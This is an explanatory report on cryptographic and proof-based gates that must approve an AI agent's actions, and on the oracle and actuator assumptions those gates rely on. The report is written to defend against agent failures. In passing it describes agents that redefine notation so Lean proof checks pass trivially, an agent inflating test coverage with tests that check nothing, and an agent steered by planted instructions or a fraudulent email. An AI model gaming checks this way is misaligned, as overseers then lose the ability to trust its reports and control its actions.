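# The oracle and actuator gap in cryptographically gated AI agent actions

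## What is a cryptographic gate, and where does its guarantee stop?

A cryptographic gate is a mechanism that must approve an AI agent's proposed action before the action can run. The gate bases its approval on signatures, votes or proofs that other parties can check afterwards. The agent can still plan and request actions, but it cannot, for example, release software, issue a prescription or move money until the gate approves.

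A gate works only on the inputs it receives, and it does not carry out the action itself. An oracle is a component that reports a fact about the outside world to the gate, such as that a parcel has arrived or a test has passed. An actuator is the software, service or device that carries out an approved action, such as a payment service or a motor controller. Both are "trusted" in the security engineering sense that their failure can break the guarantee, whether or not they deserve trust. Blockchain developers call the dependence on oracles the "oracle problem".

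### Agents, signatures and blockchains

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model and some surrounding software, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses the steps itself. It affects other systems through tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software receives and runs. A tool call typically names a function and gives values for its parameters. For example, an agent in an accounts department might produce a call that names a payment function, an account number and an amount. The model's output is only text, and no payment is made until the receiving software runs the call.

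A hash is a short, fixed-length string that an algorithm computes from data of any size. Changing a single digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same hash, so a hash can identify a document's exact content. A signer computes a digital signature from a message using a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone who held the private key signed exactly that message. An attestation is a signed statement that something is the case. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't show that it is true.

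A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many independent computers. Each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. A smart contract is a program that all the computers of a blockchain run, agreeing on the result. It can hold digital money and pay it out when certain conditions are met.

Everything below assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key or swap one document for another with the same hash. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that AI had found mathematical weaknesses in unnamed cryptographic schemes now in use. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

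### Three families of gate

The simplest gate is a vote among several checkers, each of which may be a conventional program, a second language model or a person. Each checker examines the proposed action and signs its hash if satisfied. The gate verifies the signatures and approves the action once it has enough to meet the quorum, the number of checkers that must agree. With *n* checkers and a quorum of *k*, *k* checkers must wrongly sign a bad action for the gate to approve it, and *n* − *k* + 1 checkers can block any action by withholding their signatures. If three of four checkers must agree, one faulty checker can neither get a bad action approved nor block a good one. Two faulty checkers can block a good action but need a third signature to get a bad one approved.

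Smart contracts are another family of gates. The contract's code lists the conditions for an action, and no operator can waive them unless the code grants that power, because the other computers on the network would reject the result. A common form is the multi-signature wallet, an account that releases funds only after a set number of key holders have signed the same transaction. Unlike most other gates, a smart contract is also the actuator for assets on the blockchain, because the approval and the transfer take place in one transaction. It cannot act directly outside the blockchain. To debit an ordinary bank account or unlock a warehouse door, it can only record an instruction that an outside program must then read and carry out.

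Formal gates evaluate a written policy or check a proof. Engineers write the policies in languages such as Cedar and Rego, specifying who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives a Cedar policy for an agent that deploys software. The policy permits a release only if the tests have passed, the tests cover at least 80 per cent of the code, at least two reviewers have approved, no review comment remains open, and a security scan has found no critical or high-severity vulnerability. Evaluation is deterministic, so an auditor who has the inputs can rerun the policy and check that it yields the same decision.

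A gate can instead check a proof that the requester constructs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older technique, proof-carrying authorization, in which an untrusted requester supplies credentials and a logical derivation, and a trusted verifier checks whether the derivation establishes that the policy allows the request. Constructing the derivation may take effort and ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical and doesn't depend on who constructed it or how. The requester can even be the agent whose action is in question.

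Real designs combine these families. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate collects signed attestations from several independent sources, then applies a formal policy to their contents. In a multi-signature wallet, signers vote and a smart contract counts the votes.

### Why take the decision away from the agent?

A language-model agent may misread an invoice, follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a document, or pursue something its operator never asked for. Training makes these failures less common but does not eliminate them. A gate's enforcement does not depend on the agent behaving well. If an agent lacks the bank credential, its request for a bad payment cannot move money on its own, however persuasive or often repeated.

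Salfeld-Nebgen takes the idea from institutions that deal with powerful people. A physician who prescribes a controlled substance needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration, and each comes from a separate authority. Nobody inspects the physician's train of thought. The same arrangement for software works as follows:

1. The agent declares the action it wants. A central hub, which is the gate, replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the attestations it requires.
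2. The agent visits the oracles. Each oracle checks one condition and signs its finding together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent hands the attestations to the hub, which verifies every signature against public keys registered in advance, rejects anything that has expired or belongs to another request, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies the policy.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub either executes it or issues a signed token that authorises this action and little else.

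In this scheme, the agent carries the evidence but cannot fabricate it, because it holds none of the oracles' signing keys. It also cannot reuse an earlier clearance, because the identifier inside the signed message would not match. The hub records each decision in a log where every entry depends on the hashes of earlier ones, so a third party can later recheck the signatures and the policy without taking the operator's word for them.

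A further argument for this arrangement is that software that merely intercepts tool calls has only the tool's name, the parameters and the response to work with. That is enough to block a forbidden tool or cap the number of calls per minute, but not to check a well-formed call whose correctness depends on a fact held elsewhere, such as whether a licence is still valid. A gate that requires an attestation from the licensing body at least brings that fact into the decision. Collecting attestations takes time and engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen reserves the method for high-stakes actions and lets each organisation decide which those are. The case for the design rests on a proof-of-concept implementation and worked examples from software deployment and medicine, with no measurements of how often it would prevent harm.

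### One payment in four steps

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company lets an AI agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent may pay one invoice, for 40,000 euros, once the goods have arrived. Four checkers examine the proposed payment, and three of them must approve. The agent has no bank credential. A separate payment service holds the credential and is supposed to act only on the gate's approval.

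The payment passes through four steps. First, the warehouse system, which is the oracle, signs an attestation that the goods have arrived. Second, the checkers compare the proposed payment with the invoice and the delivery report, three or more of them sign, and the gate verifies the signatures and issues its approval. Third, the payment service, which is the actuator, uses the credential to instruct the bank. Fourth, 40,000 euros move from the company's account to the supplier's.

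The gate controls only the decision. If its code is correct and the keys are safe, it establishes that holders of at least three of the four registered keys signed the hash of this payment order, and that the rule in force allowed an approval on that basis. Anyone with the records and the public keys can confirm this years later. The guarantee does not cover the goods or the money.

A formal description of such a gate makes the limit visible. Wu and colleagues specify one for high-risk actions by AI agents, with financial transfers as their test case. They place the gate at what they term the execution boundary, the last point at which something can still deny an action before it has an external effect. They write its decision as a function:

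$$\Gamma_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) \rightarrow (d, r, \pi)$$

Here *K* is a root policy, which sets the basic rules, and *P* is an operational policy, which may add requirements to *K* but not weaken it. *I* is a record of what the user asked for. The final action *x* has every parameter filled in, so for the invoice it would contain the exact amount and the recipient's account. *Ev* is the evidence, *Ctx* is any other context relevant to the decision, and *t* is the time of the decision. The output is the decision *d*, a reason code *r*, and a derivation π that lets an independent verifier confirm that the decision follows from the inputs.

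Other components supply all the data that the function takes as arguments. The delivery enters as a record in *Ev*. The gate can classify that record as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting with other evidence, and it may approve only if every required item is valid. But "valid" means that the record satisfies the declared rules for evidence, so a well-formed, freshly signed report of a delivery that never happened is also valid.

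The output is also limited, because the decision *d* does not itself move money. In this design, a positive decision can lead to an execution grant, a single-use authorisation for the approved action, which the actuator's side must then redeem. Wu and colleagues tested this part with a small reference implementation. In each of 100 trials, they ran 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In the invoice example, this property stops one approval from producing two payments. The trials stored grants in the program's own memory and simulated the action's effect, so they are evidence that the gate's bookkeeping works, but they don't show how a real payment service and a real bank would behave.

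The invoice can go wrong in four ways while the gate works perfectly:

- The warehouse system reports a delivery that never happened.
- The goods arrive, and after the check the company sends them back as defective, but the payment still goes out.
- The payment service makes a different payment from the approved one, for instance to another account.
- Someone pays the invoice by another route, such as an employee's own bank login, or the bank never completes the approved transfer.

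None of these requires a forged signature or a flaw in the voting rule, and a perfect audit of the gate's code would find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of them, stating that their specification does not establish the truth of the evidence, faithful execution, correct external outcomes, or complete mediation, the property that every path to a protected action passes through the gate. Complete mediation is also one of the classic requirements for a reference monitor, the security engineer's model of an enforcement mechanism that nobody can bypass. Their design partly handles the returned goods by checking the conditions again when the actuator redeems the grant. That check catches the return only if somebody has recorded it by then, so the gate still depends on the warehouse system as an oracle.

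## What does a proof about an action say about the world?

A vote shows who agreed to an action, and an attestation shows who reported a fact. A machine-checked proof establishes more, because if the checker works, an accepted statement follows from the agreed definitions regardless of who wrote the proof or why. But the statement is about formal objects, such as a number in a ledger, while the people who wanted the gate care about money, parcels and hotel rooms. The proof protects them only if the formal objects continue to match the real ones.

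### Provable contracts

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed to control powerful AI by placing proof checks in front of physical actions. Their central device is the provable contract, which is secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it meets a formal specification. A formal specification is a list of requirements precise enough for a machine to check. They present the provable contract as a generalisation of the smart contract, extended from blockchain transactions to drones, robots, DNA synthesisers and the processors that run AI. "Meta-contracts" would govern how people create and amend the other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

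The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the programmer. As with proof-carrying authorization, it doesn't matter who constructed the proof. Even a highly intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, so the proof could come from an AI system with bad intentions.

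Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. With provable contracts in place, the design software, the synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate.

Tegmark and Omohundro's examples differ in how much of the world the specification has to cover. A lock that opens only for the right key needs a specification about keys, while a machine that produces only designs "provably safe for humans" needs one about human biology. For both, they assume that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely as formal systems. Most of the later dispute is about this assumption.

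### A contract that checks every call

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) developed such a mechanism for an AI agent's tool calls and worked out when its proofs protect anything outside the software. In their running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

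The two sides first sign a formal contract. Its clauses must hold at every instant:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, fees included.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is pleasant, so the parties appoint an "expert" in advance, here a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. The contract's goal is confirmed rooms for all three nights and a granted visa. If the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the agency receives the 300 euros held in escrow until the work is done. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

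A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the passport and the escrow, and it confines the agent so that the contract's tools are its only way to act. Both parties confirm by remote attestation which version of the program is running. A tool call then proceeds as follows:

1. The Airlock publishes the part of its latest reading that the agent may see.
2. The agent chooses a call, such as booking a room for 900 euros, and attaches a proof.
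3. The Airlock itself derives the statement that the proof must establish, using the contract, a model of what the tool can do, and what the agent has seen.
4. A small proof checker tests the proof against that statement. If the proof fails, nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message, much as a programmer does from a compiler.
5. If the proof passes, the Airlock runs the call, takes a new reading and adds it to a log that both parties can read.

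Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an invented session. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and no proof of it exists. The expert then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same rating because the Airlock keeps the first verdict. The agent instead books the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8. Later, a supposed visa office emails to ask for the passport, and the agent tries to send it. The address is not the consulate's, so again no valid proof exists. The Airlock blocks both actions even though it cannot recognise the commission or the fraudulent email.

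The statement in step 3 has an exact form. Leaving aside changes that occur while the checker is working, it reads as follows for a tool *T*, an input *i* and a visible view *v*:

$$\forall s:\ \big(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \land C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \big(\exists s'\ D_T(i,s,s')\big) \land \big(\forall s'\ (D_T(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s'))\big)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the record before the call. The "record" is whatever the tools would report at that instant about the matters the contract covers. View(*s*) is the part the agent can see, and *C*(*s*) means that all the clauses hold. *D_T* models the tool, and *D_T*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) is true if the record might pass through *s′* at any point during the call. The agent must therefore show that, from every compliant starting state it cannot rule out, the clauses continue to hold whatever the tool might do. The condition with ∃ requires the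 model to allow at least one outcome. Without it, a call the model did not cover would pass automatically, because any claim about all the members of an empty set is true.

A proof requirement leaves the agent more freedom than a fixed policy such as the Cedar rule for software releases. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps each night at 600 euros. The cap keeps three nights within the 2,000-euro budget, but it also blocks a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. With a proof requirement, the agent can make those bookings because each one keeps the total within the budget.

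The Airlock also has to keep the clauses true between calls, when the world moves and the agent is still thinking. A control routine does this by waiting, correcting a problem or closing the contract. For an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget *B*, the paper uses a clause of the form

$$b + r h \leq B$$

where *b* is the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which charges can grow, and *h* the time a shutdown may still take. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, charges grow by at most 10 euros a minute, and stopping the jobs takes up to 5 minutes. The clause then reserves 50 euros, and the agent may never run the bill above 950 while jobs are active at that rate. Without the reserve, the control routine could notice the problem in time and still overspend while shutting down.

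Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks proofs, so a computer has confirmed that their theorems follow from their assumptions. Contracts can use the same checker, but a sound checker is not enough if the requester controls the wording of the statement. The requester could redefine the notation so that the required statement becomes simply "True", and then prove that. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already exploited changes of notation in this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock itself therefore constructs the statement from the agreed definitions.

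### From the record to the world

So far the formula concerns only the record *s*. Three more objects connect the record to the world. *w* is a configuration of the world, including the charges a bank has actually made and the rooms hotels hold. Safe(*w*) means that the world has the protection the parties want. The correspondence *ρ*(*w*, *s*) means that *s* is a valid description of *w*. A valid description need not be exact. If the record gives an upper bound on spending, an entry of 1,500 euros validly describes a world in which the family has spent 1,420.

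Ciliberto and colleagues then state two conditions. Fidelity requires the record to remain a valid description while things happen:

$$\rho(w,s) \land \Xi_T(i,s) \land \hat{E}_T(i,w,s,w',s') \Rightarrow \rho(w',s')$$

Ξ_T(*i*, *s*) means the earlier requirement that the model covers the call. Ê_T describes real rather than modelled behaviour. It is true if the tool, started on input *i* in world *w* with record *s*, can actually lead to *w′* and *s′* at some instant of its run. This includes changes that other people and services cause during the run. So if the record describes the world when a call begins, it must keep describing it throughout the call. A companion condition requires the record to describe the world when the contract starts.

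Adequacy requires the written clauses to be enough:

$$\rho(w,s) \land C(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(w)$$

This condition means that every world a compliant record validly describes is safe. A parallel condition ties the goal in the record to the outcome the parties want, so that the Airlock does not release the escrow for a trip that exists only in the record.

Theorem 3, the paper's world safety result, requires six assumptions, and a seventh extends the guarantee to every possible agent. The last column below sorts the assumptions by oracle and actuator, which the paper does not do.

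| Assumption | In plain words | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true. | The gate |
| A2, coverage | The model of each tool includes everything that can happen to the record while the tool runs. | Mainly actuators |
| A3, initialisation and control | The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls. | The gate, and actuators where the routine itself acts, as in a refund |
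| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its specification, takes correct readings, and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, at most once. | The gate and its connections to both sides |
| A5, fidelity | The record remains a valid description of the world. | Oracles and actuators |
| A6, adequacy | Obeying the clauses is enough for the protection wanted. | The people who write the contract |
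| A7, isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock. | Other routes to the action |

Fidelity appears on both sides because either the oracle or the actuator can break it. A booking service acting as an oracle makes the record false if it confirms a room it doesn't have. A payment service acting as an actuator does the same if it charges more than its instruction allows, even if every report that reached the Airlock was accurate.

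The proof of the theorem follows the contract from its start, one operation at a time. At the start, the clauses hold by A3, and the record describes the world by the companion condition in A5. Suppose both are true when a call begins. By A4, the Airlock has checked a proof for that specific call. By A1, what the proof establishes is true, so every outcome in the tool's model satisfies the clauses. By A2, what actually happens to the record is among those outcomes, so the clauses hold throughout the call. By A5, the record still describes the world. Both conditions are therefore true when the next operation begins, and the same argument applies, with A3 replacing the agent's proof whenever the control routine runs. So *ρ*(*w*(*τ*), *s*(*τ*)) and *C*(*s*(*τ*)) hold at every instant *τ* while the contract is active, and Safe(*w*(*τ*)) follows by A6.

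The argument depends on what the agent can access, not on whether it is honest. If an agent could pay suppliers or edit the ledger directly, those actions would be among the things that can happen during a call, and someone would have to justify A2 and A5 separately for each agent. With A7, one justification covers all agents.

The theorem guarantees that nothing forbidden happens before the contract closes, but not that the agent finds a proof, a service responds or a transfer completes.

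### An unrecorded fee and a mismatched trip

Suppose the family's budget is 2,000 euros and the record shows 1,980. The clause holds and every proof is valid. But the payment service adds a 3 per cent fee that nobody records, so the charge is 1,980 × 1.03 = 2,039.40 euros, and the family has overspent by 39.40 euros. If *ρ* requires the recorded amount to be at least the amount charged, then *ρ* is false and fidelity has failed. The gate cannot detect this, because it receives only the recorded 1,980 euros.

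Ciliberto and colleagues show how to build a payment ledger that avoids this. For each payment instruction *j*, let *r_j* be the limit in the Airlock's ledger, *u_j* the spending limit that the payment provider has issued, and *a_j* the total it has charged. The correspondence is

$$a_j \leq u_j \leq r_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

The payment routine writes the ledger entry before it sends the instruction, because the provider may charge the account before any acknowledgement comes back. It never lowers or deletes an entry, so the ledger already includes any charge that arrives late. Across all instructions, actual charges cannot exceed the ledger total, which the clause keeps within 2,000 euros. If the provider may exceed a limit by some tolerance, the routine must record the limit plus that tolerance. With a 3 per cent fee, the routine would have to record 2,039.40 euros for the payments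 above, so the agent could not prove that they stay within the budget. It could spend at most 1,941.74 euros before fees.

This repair requires the routine to record each instruction before sending it, which a programmer can prove. It also requires that the provider never charge more than the limit, *a_j* ≤ *u_j*. The family's proof assumes this second condition, which depends on the company and its software.

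The second failure, a failure of adequacy, occurs even though all the information is true. A contract requires a flight and a well-rated hotel, each within its price limit. The agent books a flight that lands on 12 June and a room for the nights of 2, 3 and 4 June. Both confirmations are genuine, the record lists them correctly, and every clause holds, but the family has no usable trip. Here *ρ*(*w*, *s*) and *C*(*s*) are true while Safe(*w*) is false. The contract needed another clause requiring the dates to match. A more honest hotel or a better data feed would not have helped.

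Ciliberto and colleagues, who use a similar mismatch as a warning, add that the parties must also write the definition of Safe. If they define a safe outcome as "a flight and a hotel exist", they can prove adequacy even though the trip is as useless as before. A proof of adequacy compares one formal text with another, and only the family can tell whether the definition of Safe matches what they meant.

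The two conditions also trade off against each other, because the parties choose what an entry in the record means. In the invoice example, "delivered" could mean that the warehouse reported a delivery at ten o'clock. Fidelity is then easy to maintain, because the entry stays true even if the goods go back in the afternoon. But a company that wants to pay only for goods it keeps gets little protection from a clause about what the warehouse once reported. If "delivered" instead means that the goods are in the warehouse now, the clause protects the company better, but the record has to be updated after every return. Similarly, a record that a hotel confirmed a booking on Monday stays true after a cancellation on Tuesday, but a record that the hotel is holding the room has to be updated.

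### How far can a model reach?

The theorem holds for any system that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how many real systems do. People were arguing about that before the theorem appeared.

Sceptics point to the record of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and designs. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered faults in the code, but not the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer that ran it. Developers of self-driving cars also verify parts of their software, but no proof shows that the cars will not crash.

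The threats that worry people most are harder to model than a landing. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body, possibly over years, and detailed data about the body to start from. More capable AI does not obviously remove this obstacle. It speeds up the search for proofs, but the sceptics think the difficulty lies in the earlier steps of building the model and defining harm. A customer who receives a proof about a machine also has to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Establishing that takes repeated physical inspection, which removes much of the appeal of a proof that anyone can check from a desk.

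In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, attributes the trouble to gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI add a formal world model, against which a verifier proves that the system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. He says that requiring synthesisers to prove that their DNA is safe for humans is like demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He still wants formal verification as one part of a larger portfolio.

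Supporters of provable safety reply that engineers already build durable bridges using models whose limits they understand. A computer could check that a new design obeys the same rules, and anyone could then verify the result without trusting the engineer. This argument is reasonable for ordinary construction but weaker against an adversary, because bridge-building rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A malicious designer can search for a plan that obeys every rule and still collapses, in which case the rules are no longer adequate. Supporters agree that present rules would not withstand such a search. They conclude that engineers need more formal modelling, including models of what an attacker can do, and that nobody should expose the public to a system whose risks they cannot bound.

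Another reply narrows the claim about DNA. The synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a competent authority, so it would not need to work out whether the sequence is harmful. Its hardware would erase its keys if somebody tampered with it. A proof that a machine checks signatures is much more realistic than a proof about human biology. But that proof covers only the signature, so public safety depends on the authority's judgement of the sequence. The authority is an oracle, and the machine is the kind of gate that already exists for payments and software releases.

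Ciliberto and colleagues concede much of the sceptics' case by listing the contested points as assumptions. They accept that a proof relates a system to a model, not the model to the world, so their theorem assumes fidelity rather than proving it. The worry that a model omits something a tool can do corresponds to A2, and the difficulty of defining harm corresponds to A6 and the choice of Safe. The question of whether the running machine is the one in the proof falls under A4. The demand for data about starting conditions corresponds to the requirement that the record describe the world when the contract begins.

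That last condition shows why the theorem is useful for some actions and empty for others. An empty ledger completely and correctly describes the instructions and charges so far on a new payment account, but no comparable starting record exists for a human body. A payment contract concerns only a provider's instructions and charges, which a handful of conditions can cover, while nobody has such a list for "safe for humans". The theorem therefore supports proof-carrying gates for narrow, well-documented actions such as payments, bookings and the release of documents, but not the broadest ambitions of Tegmark and Omohundro.

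### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, people usually avoided formal proofs because they took too much work. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cited seL4, the core of an operating system, as evidence that people could verify a substantial piece of software, but noted the enormous effort it had taken. They expected AI to do such work quickly and at scale. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann likewise argued that AI would transform the economics of verification. On this view, writing proofs suits language models unusually well because their mistakes do little damage. If a model invents a bad step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

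Ciliberto and colleagues note that language models were finding formal proofs at scale by 2026. Their design depends on this because the agent must produce a new proof for every call before the information it relied on goes out of date. Routine calls may need only arithmetic that Lean can do automatically, and the agent can pass harder proofs to a specialised prover that it doesn't need to trust.

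When proofs take little effort to produce, some of the assumptions become easier to establish. A payment company could then verify that its routine records an instruction before sending it, and reuse the result in thousands of contracts. But a proof checker does not detect false premises. If the model of a payment service leaves out a fee, the AI will find a correct proof about a service without fees, and the checker will accept it. Faster proving also makes it easier for an agent to find actions that satisfy a badly written clause.

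AI might also help with the premises. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest "formalizer" agents that would draft clauses from what the parties want, explain them in ordinary language, and look for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody would accept. If an agent showed the family a flight on 12 June and a hotel on 2 June, they would see at once which clause was missing. This relies on people recognising a bad outcome, which is easier for a holiday than for a long commercial agreement. The paper does not test this suggestion.

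### Who answers for the remaining assumptions?

Since no proof can discharge all the assumptions, the parties need to know what each one rests on. Ciliberto and colleagues borrow a tool from safety engineering, the assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each condition. It takes the form of a tree. The safety claim is at the top, the assumptions are below it, and under each assumption are the more specific conditions that support it. The parties give the conditions one or more of four labels:

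- **Proved:** a mathematical argument establishes the condition from stated premises.
- **Assigned:** a named party undertakes to maintain the condition and answers for failures.
- **Mitigated:** testing, monitoring or independent checks make a failure less likely or less harmful.
- **Accepted:** the parties know that the condition may fail and go ahead anyway.

For the 40,000-euro invoice, a proof could establish that the payment routine records every instruction in the ledger before sending it. The payment provider would take responsibility for never charging more than the instruction allows, and the warehouse operator would take responsibility for the accuracy of delivery reports. A regular stock count would mitigate the risk of false reports. The company might accept the risk that goods turn out to be defective after it has paid. A condition can carry more than one label, as the accuracy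 of the delivery reports does here.

The tree is most useful when something changes. If the payment provider alters its rules on who may issue instructions, the company can follow the branches from that condition up to every contract that relies on it. The labels also prevent the common mistake of assuming that a proof covers all of a "verified system". Ciliberto and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced failures in verified systems to the specifications and to the interfaces with unverified components.

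Naming a responsible party does not make a condition true, so the money still leaves the account after a false delivery report. It does determine who must cover the loss, provided that somebody can establish what happened and the responsible party can pay. Deposits or insurance could back the promise to cover losses, and a contract could automatically issue a refund when the provider's statement disagrees with the ledger. That refund would also be an action based on a report, so it would need its own argument for coverage, fidelity and adequacy.

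Ciliberto and colleagues report no field evaluation. The machine-checked results establish what follows from the assumptions, and the travel session is an illustration. Neither shows whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents can find the proofs in time, or whether the arrangement's benefits outweigh its overhead. Ciliberto and colleagues ask that any future trial count completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, because a gate that refused every request would never allow a violation.

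## Why can a gate not tell whether its inputs are true?

Fidelity, the condition that the gate's records remain a valid description of the world, depends on reports from outside the gate. The gate can compare these reports with each other but not with the world. When the warehouse system signs a statement that the goods for the 40,000-euro invoice have arrived, the gate can check every character of the statement, but it cannot observe the loading bay. Blockchain developers have worked on this problem since 2011, and their attempts show which parts of it engineering can solve.

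### The oracle problem

The computers in a blockchain network reach agreement by each rerunning the recorded transactions and calculating every balance. If somebody tries to spend money they don't have, all the computers find the same error and reject the transaction. This works because the result depends only on data that the network already holds. That data doesn't include whether a parcel has arrived or what wheat costs today, and no calculation can produce those facts. The computers also can't each look up the price on the web, because two of them might get different answers and would then disagree about the state of the chain.

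Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, wrote in 2011 that because Bitcoin's computers "cannot measure arbitrary conditions", users must rely on an "oracle". Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, traces what happened next. Some early developers regarded outside data as "cheating", since the point of a blockchain was to avoid relying on anybody's word. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, also doubted oracles and preferred other solutions, but left the project without implementing them. When the Ethereum blockchain allowed elaborate smart contracts, developers hurriedly used whatever oracles existed. Manipulated oracles have since cost users of blockchain-based finance billions of dollars.

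Developers tried several ways to make oracles more reliable. Oraclize, an early service, supplied cryptographic proof that data had come unaltered from a particular source, but the source could still be wrong. Orisi collected the same data from several anonymous reporters, but they could collude, or one person could pose as many of them. Truthcoin, which dates from 2014, aimed to make honesty the most profitable strategy, but its design was so complex that it was still in development in 2025. Augur and Witnet represented a reporter's reputation as tokens, which can be sold or stolen. API3 lets the original owner of the data publish it directly, without a middleman, but the owner can still make mistakes, and nobody can compel an owner to take part.

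Some partial solutions work well for a narrow purpose. Many lending contracts need the current price of an asset, and an attacker can profit by briefly distorting that price. A time-weighted average makes this harder. If an asset trades at 100 euros for 59 minutes and at 1,000 euros for one minute, the average over the hour is (59 × 100 + 1 × 1,000) / 60 = 115 euros, so the spike raises the contract's price by only 15%. But if the asset really was worth 1,000 euros in that last minute, the contract's price is far too low. Caldarelli points out that an outlier can be correct and that the average is not necessarily the true price.

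Caldarelli concludes that the problem is "epistemological", meaning that it concerns what can be known from within a system, and that better blockchain engineering cannot remove it. Ethereum needs an oracle even for transactions on other blockchains, because it cannot observe them any more than it can observe a parcel.

### Who sent it, was it altered, and is it true?

The phrase "verified data" conflates three properties of a report: its origin (who issued it), its integrity (whether anyone has changed it since), and its truth (whether it describes the world accurately). A digital signature establishes origin and integrity, provided that the signer has kept the private key safe. It does not show that the report is true, because the signing algorithm processes a message as a string of digits in the same way whether or not its content is true.

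Caldarelli illustrates the difference with academic certificates that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signs and records on the Bitcoin blockchain. Anyone can upload a forged MIT certificate, but a simple check exposes it because the forger doesn't have MIT's key. If MIT itself signed a certificate for somebody who never studied there, every check would succeed. Caldarelli finds the idea of MIT doing this laughable and says that people can rely on the certificate because they trust the university, not because of the blockchain.

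That is reasonable for a university that has a reputation to protect and keeps its own student records. But a signed statement can be false because the signer is lying or because the signer is mistaken. Reputation protects well against lies but much less well against mistakes, particularly those an attacker has arranged. For example, a warehouse clerk who scans the label on an empty box will sign a false delivery report in good faith.

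### A software release, attestation by attestation

Salfeld-Nebgen gives a worked example that shows where the checks stop. An AI agent has finished a new feature and declares to the action hub, which is the gate, that it intends to release the feature to customers. The hub issues the identifier "int-7f3a" and requires three attestations, one each from the system that automatically builds and tests the code, the code-review system and a security scanner. The testing system reports that the tests passed and that they cover 94.2 per cent of the code. It signs this report together with the identifier, its own name and an expiry time.

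After its usual checks on signatures, identifiers, expiry times and completeness, the hub merges the contents of the three attestations into one set of facts. If two oracles use the same name for a field, the hub adds the source to the name to keep the fields distinct.

The hub then evaluates the release policy. The policy requires 80 per cent coverage, so 94.2 per cent is enough. If the reviews and the scan also meet their conditions, the hub permits the release. It refuses by default, including when a fact is missing or unclear.

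The hub's checks establish that the number 94.2 came from the registered testing system, belongs to this release, is recent and has not been altered. None of them examines the tests themselves. An intruder on the testing system could have entered the number by hand. An agent without access to a signing key may also be able to influence the number by controlling what the report measures. Coverage measures how much of the code runs during the tests, so an agent that writes its own tests can reach a high figure with tests that run the code but never check the results. The testing system would then sign an accurate measurement of worthless tests, which is a failure of adequacy and also illustrates the risk of relying on an oracle.

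Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can confirm who signed a report but not whether its content is correct, so the integrity of the oracles is "a foundational assumption". A compromised oracle or a leaked key undermines the guarantee for the conditions that oracle covers.

Each of the three oracles in this example attests to a different fact, so they don't check one another. The security scanner, for instance, receives no test results and cannot contradict the testing system. An attacker who wants to release code that fails its tests therefore has to corrupt only the testing system. Using separate oracles does prevent a corrupted testing system from also attesting to the reviews and the scan.

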